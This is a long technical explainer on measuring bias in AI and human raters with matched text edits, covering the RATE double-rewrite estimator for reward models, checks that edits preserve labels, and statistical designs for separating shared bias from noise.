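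Two opposite rewrites need not be equally strong. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted hedges, such as "appears", and boosters, which are words that stress certainty, in every 1,000 words of their papers:

| Version | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| High confidence | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Low confidence | 13.6 | 0.7 |

The original papers contained few hedges to remove, so the high- and low-confidence versions differ mainly in added hedging. In narrower edits, adding hedges to the high-confidence versions lowered the scores of all three AI reviewers tested, while removing boosters had a smaller effect that was statistically significant for only one of them. It is therefore more accurate to say that AI reviewers penalise heavy hedging than that they reward confidence.

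Another remedy is to subtract the effect of a placebo edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) examines systems that rewrite background passages before a language model uses them to answer a question. To measure how much the answer's presence in a passage matters, the study replaces the answer with a blank, records how far the model's performance falls, and subtracts the fall caused by blanking out something else. A tester studying tone could have a model reword a neutral sentence and subtract any resulting shift in the rating from the shift caused by the tone edit. This works only if the neutral edit causes the same unintended changes as the tone edit.

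### The RATE method

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, removes the effect of rewriting by rewriting twice. Reber and colleagues designed it for reward models. Let *R(x, y)* be the score a reward model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let *W* be the target feature, equal to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. For a given answer, *y(1)* and *y(0)* are ideal versions with and without the feature, identical in every other way. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

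$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where the capital letters indicate that the prompt and answer come from a random sample. This is the average shift that perfect matched pairs would show.

Nobody has perfect pairs. If Re(*y*, *w*) is what a language model returns when asked to give *y* the feature value *w*, the rewrite error is the difference between the score of that text and the score of the ideal version:

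$$\varepsilon_w = R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, w)) - R(x, y(w)).$$

The tester can't measure this error, because that would require the ideal version. A comparison of an original with its rewrite includes the whole error, since only one of the two texts has been through the model. RATE therefore sets the original aside. It has the model rewrite the answer to switch the feature, then rewrite the result to switch it back, and compares the two rewritten texts. Leaving out *x* for brevity, the estimate from one answer is

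$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ began without the feature,}\\[4pt] R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ began with it.}\end{cases}$$

The average of δ over all answers estimates the ATE. Averaging over only the answers that originally had the feature, or only those that originally lacked it, estimates the effect for that group. The effects for the two groups can differ, for instance if making a confident answer hesitant lowers its rating more than making a hesitant answer confident raises it.

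Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for confident tone and deducts 2 points for typos, and the rewriting model fixes typos whatever it is asked to do. In this invented example, a clean hesitant answer scores 5:

| Original answer | Original score | After first rewrite | After second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant, with typos | 3 | 6 (confident) | 5 (hesitant) | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
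| Confident, with typos | 4 | 5 (hesitant) | 6 (confident) | 4 − 5 = −1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Confident, no typos | 6 | 5 (hesitant) | 6 (confident) | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

In the first row, confident tone appears to add 3 points when measured with a single rewrite, but 2 of those points come from the repaired typos. In the second row, the same repair makes confident tone appear to lower the rating. RATE compares two texts without typos and finds that confident tone adds 1 point in both rows.

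If the sample contained equal numbers of the first two kinds of answer, the single-rewrite estimates would average 1, the true effect, and the errors would go unnoticed. The average is wrong when the off-target feature is more common in one group than the other. For example, with equal numbers of hesitant answers with typos and confident answers without them, the single-rewrite average is 2.

Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to begin with a vowel or a consonant. The first letter should hardly affect a reward model's score. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o corrected the spelling when it rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. It stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first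 rewrite, therefore made the vowel look 2 points worse. RATE, which compares the two rewrites, found no difference. Across the whole sample, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative with more typos, while RATE's stayed near zero.

### What the theorem guarantees

Reber and colleagues divide an answer's features into the target feature *W*, features *Z* that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may change (such as spelling). They then make two assumptions.

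The first is that rewrite errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whichever way the model switches *W*, the new ξ comes from the same probability distribution. The model can vary its changes from one rewrite to the next, but it must be as likely to fix typos when it makes an answer confident as when it makes one hesitant.

The second assumption is that the effects on the score are additive:

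$$R = R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(X, \xi).$$

In other words, a typo costs the same number of points in a confident answer as in a hesitant one.

The result follows in one step. Write ξ₁ for the changeable features of the rewritten text that has the target feature, and ξ₀ for those of the one that lacks it. For a given answer,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = R_{W,Z}(1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_{\xi}(\xi_1)] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\xi}(\xi_0)].$$

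By the first assumption, ξ₁ and ξ₀ have the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel and leave only the effect of the target feature.

Under the theorem, RATE's estimates are unbiased if scores are bounded and the answers are an independent random sample that can include both kinds. Their typical error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as many answers halve it. This guarantee applies only to averages, and the off-target changes in any single pair may not cancel at all. Reber and colleagues also describe their assumptions as merely sufficient, and say the theorem is meant to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer under some conditions.

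### When the errors don't cancel

Suppose the rewriting model also adds a supporting detail when it makes an answer confident and removes the detail when it makes the answer hesitant. If the detail raises the rating by half a point, RATE gives an effect of 1.5 instead of 1. The error occurs only in the confident versions, so a second rewrite can't cancel it, and a larger sample makes the wrong estimate more precise.

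Length is especially hard to change without changing content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to study preferences for long answers, among other features. In its example, the base answer is a sentence saying that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. A rater may prefer it for the added advice rather than the length. Dev and colleagues also define their longer versions as ones with additional explanation. If raters are judging usefulness, these edits don't isolate length, even if a model rewrites the answers many times.

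Reber and colleagues give examples of a similar problem with sentiment. One answer listed vegetables and herbs that were "popular choices". Asked for a more negative version, GPT-4o called them "unpopular choices", which changes a factual claim. Asked to make that version positive again, it called them "unique and exciting options", which didn't restore the original claim. Neutral questions were also a problem because they have no sentiment to reverse. A question about folding clothes to "the same size" became one about folding them to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues checked samples of the output for such cases and used only datasets in which the feature was consistently well defined.

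Errors that build up with each rewrite also violate the first assumption. A model that adds a polite phrase every time will have added two by the second rewrite, whereas a typo corrected in the first rewrite needs no further correction. If each phrase raises the score by half a point and the true effect of confidence is 1 point, the estimated effect is 0.5 for answers that began hesitant and 1.5 for answers that began confident. The overall average is right if the two groups are equally large, but the separate estimates differ even though the true effect is the same in both groups.

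Additivity can fail even if the rewriting model treats both directions alike. For example, a confident tone might add a point to the rating of a clean answer but nothing to that of an answer full of typos, which looks careless in any tone. RATE compares clean texts, so it would report an effect of 1 point, which is correct for clean answers but wrong for the messy ones the tester started with.

A tester can partly check for this by resampling the answers so that the target feature and another feature occur together more and more often. This shouldn't change the target's true effect, so an estimate that drifts is picking up the other feature. In the film-review classifier test, RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero as the share of long reviews that were positive rose, while the single-rewrite estimate gradually became more negative. But the check covers only features the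 tester thinks to vary, and it can't detect a detail that the model adds every time it makes an answer longer.

### When people are the raters

A tester can also show RATE's pairs to people, because the rewriting does not depend on who does the rating. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people 100 pairs for each of five features, collected three judgements per pair and took the majority. For the four features they tested through the recruitment platform Prolific, they paid $1 per judgement, or about $300 per feature. At that price, having people rate both versions of 25,000 film reviews once would cost $50,000. Reber and colleagues spent $60 on rewriting that many reviews.

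Human ratings are also noisier. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so the only errors in a RATE test come from the rewriting and the choice of answers. People disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that even their majority votes may be somewhat noisy. With only 100 pairs, a small shift is hard to distinguish from chance.

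Reward models score each answer separately, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants saw both versions together and chose the better one or declared a tie. List formatting was much more strongly associated with people's choices in these pairs than in ordinary preference data. The researchers suggest that isolating the feature may have made it more noticeable. Showing each version to a separate group of raters avoids this but adds noise, because differences between the groups no longer cancel out when the two versions are compared.

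Human raters may also react to the rewriting itself. By the second rewrite, both versions may sound like a language model, and a rater who recognises the style may trust neither. The comparison would still be fair, but it would measure reactions to machine-sounding text. This matters most for personal writing, such as a social-media post, where raters respond partly to the author's own phrasing.

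Human ratings are expensive, so studies that use them tend to be small enough for someone to edit the answers by hand. One careful person can edit 100 answers in a few days, changing only a word or two in each. This keeps the rest of the original wording and avoids most of the errors that RATE has to cancel. RATE is valuable mainly for sets too large to edit by hand, such as 25,000 reviews.

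## How is it checked that an edit leaves the correct label unchanged?

A tester who wants to lengthen "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" without changing its content might write "As is well known, the Suez Canal opened in 1869." The new sentence also claims that most people know this. If raters must judge whether everything in the answer is true, a rater who accepts the first version and rejects the second may have noticed a real difference.

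Edits that look harmless often fail when checked. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, studied AI systems in which one model explains an answer and another checks whether the evidence supports it. They prompted a language model to paraphrase the explanations without changing their meaning. In an audit of 50 paraphrases, 36 were strictly valid, and 43 were acceptable under a more lenient standard. The checking model changed its judgement after 1–4% of paraphrases, so the faulty ones could account for every change. Published test sets have similar problems. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four test sets that use pairs of contrasting sentences to measure stereotyping, and listed a range of pitfalls that threaten their validity.

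Faulty pairs weaken the minimum error rate from the first section. Suppose the two versions have different correct labels in a share *q* of the matched pairs. In the worst case all of those pairs flip, and their flips need not contain any mistakes. That leaves a share *f* − *q* of pairs whose flips must contain one, so

$$\text{average error rate over the two versions} \;\ge\; \frac{f-q}{2}.$$

With the 18% flip rate in the earlier example, the minimum error rate falls from 9% to 7% if the edit changed the correct label in 4% of pairs. If it did so in 18% of pairs, the minimum is zero, because every flip could be correct.

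Some edits, such as changes to spelling, are easy to check, but edits that add or replace words are harder. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests language models on French questions with altered spelling. Three reviewers each judged 420 altered versions and were unanimous on 98.33% of them.

### Letting people decide

Chen and colleagues needed pairs of scientific claims for their criterion, which was whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits were meant to be neutral, such as reordering the clauses. Others were meant to make the claim go too far by widening its scope (changing "in this basin" to "in all basins") or increasing its strength (deleting "may").

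One language model wrote the edits. A model from a different family then checked, among other things, that the facts had not changed and that the two versions were similar in length. Three paid annotators decided whether the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. The AI judges under test came from other model families, so no judge rated edits that its own family had written or checked.

The annotators saw the two sentences in random order, along with evidence from the source article. They did not know which sentence had been edited, what kind of edit it was or what any model's output had been. The researchers mixed neutral and label-changing pairs together. For each pair, annotators said whether the first sentence, the second or neither claimed more than the evidence supported, or that they couldn't tell. They also had to quote the unsupported words so that the researchers could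 see what a disagreement was about.

Before collecting any labels, the researchers set a minimum agreement of 0.75, meaning that two annotators had to agree, on average, on at least 75% of pairs. They planned to leave out any type of edit below that minimum and report it as not measurable. They chose this over reporting a wide margin of error, which they thought would still imply that the question had a clear answer.

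They used raw agreement because kappa, the usual statistic that corrects for chance, can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Chance alone would then produce almost complete agreement, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. For example, edits that made a sentence more formal had a raw agreement of 0.976 but a kappa of only 0.324. However, raw agreement can be high even when annotators are careless, since annotators who answered "neither" out of habit would agree almost perfectly. The label-changing pairs help to rule that out, because the majority saw the intended change in 246 of 288 of them.

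The other 190 of the 478 pairs had edits that were meant to be neutral:

| Edit | Pairs | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the formatting | 20 | 1.000 | Kept |
| Making the register more formal | 55 | 0.976 | Kept |
| Reordering clauses | 23 | 0.971 | Kept |
| Padding | 59 | 0.689 | Excluded |
| Elaboration | 33 | 0.404 | Excluded |

When three people split two against one, only one of the three pairs agrees. An agreement of 0.404 therefore means all three people agreed on just 4 of the 33 elaborations.

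Annotators can agree that an edit failed, so high agreement alone doesn't show that it worked. One type of label-changing edit restated a single observation as a general property. Annotators agreed about these pairs at a rate of 0.852, but confirmed the intended change in only 26 of the 45 pairs. In many of the others, they agreed that the claim had stayed the same.

### Filler that made claims

The two excluded edits were the ones that changed length. In an early batch, the model that wrote them padded sentences with phrases such as "as is often observed", "in practice" and "as is well known". Each phrase adds a claim that was not in the evidence, even though it reads like filler. In 67.4% of the 46 pairs, most annotators found that one version claimed more than the other.

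Chen and colleagues revised their instructions to the model three times without solving the problem. They then wrote a fixed list of such markers and had a program check every edit against it. In a new batch of 46 pairs, with the same annotators, the figure fell to 10.9%. The program worked better than the instructions because it enforced the rule rather than relying on a model to follow it. However, it can only catch phrases that somebody has thought to list.

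Removing these phrases did not improve agreement, which slipped from 0.601 to 0.572 because the annotators still disagreed about explanatory glosses, such as expanding "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator thought the edit had changed the claim in 32 of the 46 new pairs, while the other two almost never did. Those two took the gloss as a more precise name for the same thing. The third annotator's view was also reasonable, because the gloss adds the claim that the particles are artificial.

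The annotators' written instructions did not cover such glosses. Chen and colleagues later added a rule that a gloss does not change a claim's scope, but did not apply it to labels they had already collected. Their study therefore has no result on whether length alone affects AI judges.

Dev and colleagues used a less strict check. Their tests of AI judges included longer and shorter rewrites and used ten samples from each of three benchmarks. They set no agreement threshold and accepted the rewrites unchanged because, on human review, the rewrites appeared to do what was intended. Annotators working to a threshold could not agree about padding and elaboration, so some of the length effects in less strict studies may be reactions to added content.

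### Invariance and sensitivity

Because a rater who never changes a verdict passes every invariance test, Chen and colleagues report two measures for each judge. Let *J(x)* be the judge's verdict on item *x*, and *T(x)* the item after an edit. Then

$$\text{invariance} = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(T(x))\big] \quad\text{for neutral edits,}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Pr\big[J(x) \ne J(T(x))\big] \quad\text{for label-changing edits.}$$

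Invariance is 1 minus the flip rate. A rater who gives every item the same score has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one who changes the verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both average 0.5, so a single combined score can hide how a rater is failing. Sensitivity also means little by itself, because a rater who changes verdicts at random will respond to many label-changing edits.

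The seven AI judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity, but individual judges differed widely. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.979 for invariance and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.917, so Llama would have ranked higher on an invariance test alone. But Llama changed its verdict on only 9.3% of the edits that should have changed it, compared with 56.1% for Claude.

Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, found a similar pattern with a tool that runs both kinds of test. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that judges score from 1 to 10, the small model Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate of three judges but also the most stable. It changed its score after 2.4–2.8% of neutral edits, compared with about 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most accurate judge. When the researchers made answers worse, Gemma lowered its score about half the time and DeepSeek about two thirds of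 the time.

Edits meant to change the label need checking too, because a judge may ignore an edit that barely changed anything. When Hassell and colleagues switched the model that wrote their edits, the flip rate on neutral edits moved by 0.5 percentage points on average, but the rate at which judges noticed worse answers moved by 7.5 points. A simple precaution is to recalculate the results without the doubtful pairs. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematical reasoning into formal language, uses 12,784 edits meant to make a step of reasoning invalid. AI reviewers judged 97.8% of them effective, and leaving out the rest changed each main score by at most 0.01.

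### When the checkers share the bias

Checking edits can be circular, because the annotators who check them may share the bias being tested. If confident wording makes a sentence seem to say more than it does, annotators may wrongly decide that a confident and a hesitant version make different claims. They would then reject some sound pairs, most often those in which tone has the strongest effect.

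This would make the bias look smaller. In the earlier example, 180 of 1,000 pairs flipped. If the annotators wrongly reject half of those 180 pairs and keep all the others, 90 flips remain among 910 pairs, and the flip rate falls from 18% to about 10%.

An agreement threshold doesn't prevent this, because people with the same bias agree with one another. Chen and colleagues discovered that glosses were disputable only because one of their three annotators read them differently. If that annotator had read them as the other two did, all three would have passed the glosses as neutral.

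The same study shows how circularity can distort a sensitivity test. In an early version, an edit was kept only if the AI checker agreed that it made the claim go further. The checker rejected all 12 of the strength-increasing edits it examined, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. In the final version, the researchers recorded the checker's verdicts but did not use them to exclude edits. The checker flagged 24.1% of edits to scope and only 8.8% of edits to strength. The judges were also less sensitive to strength (0.262) than to scope (0.383). If the checker's verdicts had still been used to exclude edits, the test would have contained mainly changes that models detect, and it would have overstated the judges' sensitivity.

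Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured such blind spots by planting errors. Klein had two AI models check that edits to product reviews left the reviewer's opinion unchanged. To test the checkers, Klein took edits that both had accepted, added a known error to each and submitted them again. Both models usually caught a reversed opinion. But gpt-oss-120b accepted 58–68% of the edits that made the opinion clearly stronger or weaker, even though it had written those changes itself. The other model, from the Qwen family, accepted 18%.

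Klein accepted an edit only if both models approved it. On restaurant reviews that people had already labelled, this raised the share of sound pairs from 83% to 94%, but also threw out half the sound pairs. A tester could plant errors for human annotators in the same way to measure how often they miss a known kind of change, but this would not reveal a kind of change that the tester had also overlooked.

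### Partial remedies

Showing annotators both versions side by side makes their task easier than the raters'. A rater who sees one answer about the Suez Canal has to decide whether the date is right, and may rely on the answer's tone. An annotator who sees both answers only has to notice that they give the same date. Hiding which version was edited keeps annotators from looking for faults in the edited one. But the style may reveal which version that is, and comparing the versions doesn't help annotators who misunderstand one of them.

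People who check an edit are less likely to bring in the bias being tested if they are asked a narrow question. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, collected 720 pairs of online comments that differed in the group they mentioned, such as Christians or Muslims. They asked nine crowd workers per pair whether a content moderator should treat the two comments alike. That is very close to the question an invariance test is supposed to answer, so a worker who is quicker to take offence on behalf of one group could bring that bias into the check. The workers also answered the narrower question of whether the content was the same apart from the group. For pairs written by GPT-3, workers favoured equal treatment in 83.2% of answers but said the content was the same in only 78.4%, so some approved pairs despite seeing another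 difference.

A question can also be too narrow. One edit changed only "You boys" to "You Hindus" in a remark about fishing on holiday, but annotators often rejected pairs like this because naming the group can sound mocking. When the criterion is offensiveness, the correct label depends partly on how a comment sounds, and narrowing the question doesn't remove the need to judge that.

One annotator per pair is rarely enough. Dorner and colleagues took 500 unusually doubtful pairs, which a single worker had approved and their own model had approved with little confidence, and asked two more people about each. The majority of the three annotators rejected 47% of the pairs.

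When an edit changes the dialect of a text, it makes sense to ask people who speak that dialect whether the meaning is the same. In *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), certified court reporters transcribed recordings of African American English. According to a summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender (2019), they were 82.9% accurate, and in 31% of 2,241 transcriptions their errors changed the content of what the speaker had said. Written posts are easier to follow than speech, but these results suggest that people who don't speak a dialect may be poor judges of whether a rewrite keeps the meaning.

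*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had three native speakers check 2,000 tweets that a language model had translated into standard English. All three agreed on whether the meaning matched in 91.3% of cases. *VALUE* (2022) had three speakers judge whether the grammar was acceptable in each of 2,556 sentences that a set of rules had converted into the dialect. Acceptable grammar doesn't establish that the two versions deserve the same label. The word "acceptability" also upset some of the speakers because it recalled a history of outsiders calling their speech incorrect.

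The choice of annotators can affect which differences count as legitimate, so testers should say who the annotators were. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), people who spoke African American English, or used the features of it under study, were more likely than others to want an AI system to adapt its replies to a user's dialect. For a feature such as confident tone, there is no obvious group of insiders to ask.

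The circularity is smallest when the edit leaves the text unchanged. If a tester changes only the author's name or the order of two answers, nobody has to judge whether the wording still means the same. Changes to spacing are nearly as safe, because a program can remove the spaces and confirm that the remaining characters match. The tester should still decide beforehand whether the name or the order is relevant to the criterion.

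Tone and length can't be changed without altering the text, but a tester can at least check whether the result depends on pairs that annotators disagreed on. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the judges' sensitivity to scope and to strength was 0.121 across all retained pairs and 0.125 across the 217 on which the annotators were unanimous, so disagreement among the annotators does not explain the gap.

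## How is a shared bias told apart from noise and individual quirks?

Even with a sound matched pair, a difference between two ratings may not be caused by the edit. Suppose one rater gives the confident Suez answer 4 out of 5 for accuracy and another gives the hesitant answer 3. Tone may explain the gap, but the second rater may also be stricter, dislike hedging more than most people, or have been distracted. A tester needs many ratings to separate these explanations, and has to decide which raters see which version.

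### One version, or both at separate times

In the simplest design, each rater sees only one version of an item. Half rate the confident Suez answer and half the hesitant one. This measures how tone affects people who, like most readers, have nothing to compare the answer with. But one group may happen to contain stricter raters, so the tester needs large groups.

Each rater can score both confident and hesitant answers without seeing the same claim twice. With 40 claims, half the raters might see claims 1–20 worded confidently and 21–40 hesitantly, while the other half see the reverse. The tester then compares each rater's scores for confident answers with their scores for hesitant ones, which cancels out differences in how strict the raters are. Every claim appears equally often in each tone, so easy claims don't favour either. An observant rater may still notice the mix of tones.

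The tester can also have each rater score both versions of the same claim at separate times. This usually gives a more precise estimate, but the first rating may influence the second. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) measured both in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They ran six survey experiments with 13,163 US adults and chose at random which experiments would ask each person for an opinion twice. Asking twice roughly halved the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), but it also shrank the measured effects by 20% on average.

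Three of the experiments resembled an invariance test because people who answered twice saw two wordings of a question, such as spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The average shrinkage in these experiments was 15%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But in one of the three samples, moving a proposed methadone clinic further from people's homes raised support by 77% more when they answered about both distances than when they answered about one.

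Whether the extra precision is worth the shrinkage depends on the number of raters and the size of the true shift. Suppose the true shift is 0.30 points, and the standard error is 0.07 if raters see one version and 0.035 if they see both. If the two-version design shrinks the measured shift by 20%, that adds an error of 0.06, for a typical total error of √(0.06² + 0.035²), or about 0.07, the same as the one-version design. With four times as many raters, the typical error falls to 0.035 for the one-version design but only to about 0.06 for the two-version design, because more raters don't reduce the shrinkage. If the true shift is only 0.10, shrinkage adds an error of just 0.02, and the two-version design is better with the original number of raters.

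### What counterbalancing can and cannot fix

If everyone rated the confident version first, a tester could mistake the effects of tiredness for those of tone. The standard precaution is counterbalancing, where half the raters see the confident version first and the other half see the hesitant one first. If raters score whatever comes second 0.2 points lower, the drop affects both tones equally and cancels out.

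Counterbalancing does not cancel an influence that depends on which version came first. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, worked out the resulting error. Let β be the true average shift towards the confident version. Let *a*(hesitant) be the average amount by which seeing the hesitant version first changes the second rating, and *a*(confident) the same for seeing the confident version first. With both orders given equal weight, the expected estimate is

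$$\beta + \frac{a(\text{hesitant}) - a(\text{confident})}{2}.$$

The estimate is correct if the two amounts are equal, even if neither is zero. The tiredness in the example above meets this condition, but a wish to be consistent does not.

Suppose raters would normally give the confident version 4.0 and the hesitant version 3.7, but move their second rating halfway towards their first. Raters who see the confident version first give it 4.0 and then give the hesitant version 3.85. Raters who see the hesitant version first give it 3.7 and then give the confident version 3.85. Both groups show a shift of 0.15, half the true shift of 0.3, even though the tester counterbalanced the order perfectly.

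Testing for such carryover is not a reliable safeguard. Liu and Zhang took data from 453 people in an earlier version of the welfare experiment, which used a three-point scale, and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of people who saw the wordings in one order. The usual test did not detect this artificial carryover. They also show that researchers who combine both rounds only when the test finds nothing typically report margins of error that are too narrow. They still endorse asking people twice, but recommend that researchers explain why they expect equal carryover and report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result.

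The first round is also a one-version test, because nobody has yet seen the other version. In the welfare data, the effect was 0.29 points (standard error 0.070) using first answers alone and 0.28 points (standard error 0.033) using both rounds. A tester who collects both rounds can therefore report both effects, and should be suspicious if the combined effect is much smaller.

### Raters who guess the purpose

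If raters guess from the two versions that a study is about tone, they may give both the same score, or they may exaggerate the difference because they think the tester wants one.

Jordan and colleagues found some evidence that measured effects shrink when people remember their earlier answer. In three of their experiments, they asked people who had answered twice whether their opinion had changed since the earlier question. The measured effects were 54% smaller than in the one-answer design among people who correctly said whether their answer had changed, and 2% smaller among the rest. This fits the idea that people tend to stick to an answer they remember, but the researchers warn that dividing people by something they said after the experiment could itself produce such a gap. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage.

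Testers can make the purpose harder to guess by mixing in unrelated items and varying several features at once. They can also ask raters at the end what they thought the study was about, though excluding those who guessed correctly has the same problem as dividing people by their memory. Carryover is mainly a concern with people, because an AI judge that receives each version in a fresh conversation has no access to its earlier ratings.

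### Why a tie side by side proves little

Showing raters both versions together measures whether they prefer one when they can see exactly how the two differ. Most raters who see both Suez answers will probably call them equally accurate. This is good evidence that they don't think tone should count, but it doesn't show that they ignore tone when they see only one answer.

A hiring experiment found large differences between judging candidates one at a time and judging them together. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, had students act as employers and pick a worker for a maths or word-search task. The employers earned more if their worker did well, and could take a random worker instead of a candidate on offer. Men and women performed about equally well. In the maths task, when employers considered one candidate at a time, 65% accepted a man who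 had scored 9 in an earlier round, but only 44% accepted a woman who had scored 10. When employers considered these two candidates together, 3% chose the man and 57% the woman.

Across both tasks, employers who saw two candidates together chose the one whose gender fitted the stereotype for the task 32% of the time and the other 31%. A tester who had run only that comparison might have concluded that gender made no difference. The candidates in each pair weren't matched, because their scores also differed, so the experiment doesn't show how employers would have chosen between two equally good candidates.

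Preference data also come from side-by-side comparisons, but the two answers usually differ in content as well as style. A tester can imitate this by pairing each version with the same rival. For example, some raters compare the confident Suez answer with a rival that gives 1859, and others compare the hesitant answer with that rival. If the confident answer beats the rival more often, tone is affecting the choice, even if raters would call the confident and hesitant answers a tie when comparing them directly.

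### A model of a rating

A simple model separates shared bias from the other reasons why ratings differ. Let *Y* be the rating that rater *j* gives item *i*, and let *z* be 1 if the item has the target feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$Y_{ijz} = q_i + z\,(\beta + b_j) + \varepsilon_{ijz}.$$

Here *q* is the quality of the item as raters see it, β is the shared bias, *b* is the rater-specific bias, which averages zero across raters, and ε is noise. The model omits each rater's strictness because it cancels when the tester subtracts one average from another for the same rater.

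Suppose 50 raters each score 20 confident answers and 20 hesitant ones on a five-point scale, and the rotation described earlier has removed differences between items. The shared bias is 0.30 points. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is 0.40 points for rater-specific biases and 0.90 points for the noise in a single rating.

For each rater, the tester subtracts the average hesitant score from the average confident one. Noise contributes 0.90² × (1/20 + 1/20) = 0.081 to the variance of this difference, and rater-specific bias contributes 0.40² = 0.16. Averaging over 50 raters gives a standard error of

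$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.081}{50}} \approx 0.07.$$

If the estimated shift is 0.30, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 0.16 to 0.44. Zero is well outside this interval, so noise and individual quirks are unlikely to explain the whole shift.

The tester can't observe the spread of rater-specific biases directly, but can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the 50 differences. The differences have a variance of about 0.241, and the scatter among each rater's own scores for one version shows that noise accounts for 0.081 of it. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.40. If rater-specific biases follow a bell curve, about 77% of raters have a total bias in favour of confident answers, since zero is 0.75 standard deviations below the average. Only about 73% of the raw differences would favour confident answers,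 because noise makes some raters appear to lean the other way.

Larger studies narrow the interval but leave the bias where it was:

| Raters | Ratings of each version per rater | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.069 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.058 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.007 | 0.29 to 0.31 |

Getting four times as many raters improves the estimate of a shared bias more than getting ten times as many ratings from the same people, because extra ratings reduce only the noise, while extra raters also average out individual quirks. Even with 5,000 raters, the shared bias still makes the average score for confident answers 0.30 points too high relative to hesitant ones, but the tester can be more certain of that figure.

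A common mistake is to treat all 2,000 ratings from the 50 raters as independent. This gives a standard error of about 0.04, which is too small because each rater's 20 ratings of confident answers share that rater's quirk.

An average shift also doesn't show that most raters share it. An average of 0.30 could arise because 30% of raters add a full point for confidence and the rest add nothing. More ratings would help a majority vote in that case, because most raters are unaffected, but they would not remove a bias that most raters share. The tester should therefore look at the spread of individual shifts as well as their average.

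An edit may also affect some items more than others, which the model leaves out. If the effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.30 and the study uses 20 items, this variation contributes a standard error of 0.30/√20 = 0.067 to the estimated effect on answers in general. Combined with the original 0.069, it gives a standard error of about 0.10 and widens the interval to 0.11–0.49. Using more items would reduce this source of uncertainty, but recruiting more raters would not.

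### Testing for a shift

The usual test for graded ratings is the paired t-test, which takes one difference per rater and divides the average difference by its standard error. In the example, *t* = 0.30/0.069, or about 4.3. If there were no shared bias, a value at least this far from zero would occur less than once in 5,000 tests. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

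If raters see both versions at separate times, the paired t-test works best when equal numbers see each order. Liu and Zhang duplicated some participants in the welfare data so that twice as many had seen one order as the other, and the test's estimate and standard error were then off by 3–5%. Calculating the average difference for each order and weighting the two averages equally corrects this.

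With a single AI judge, the tester takes one difference per item instead of one per rater. The result applies only to that judge, because its rater-specific bias is part of every rating it gives. To support a claim about AI judges in general, the tester needs several judges, preferably from different developers.

When raters give yes-or-no labels, the equivalent is McNemar's test, which checks whether the flips split between the two directions more unevenly than tosses of a fair coin would. For the 140 and 40 flips in the first section's table, the test statistic is

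$$\frac{(140-40)^2}{140+40} \approx 55.6,$$

and chance would produce a value that large less than once in a billion tests. If the same 180 flips had split 95 to 85, the statistic would be 0.56, which chance exceeds almost half the time. The flip rate is 18% in both cases.

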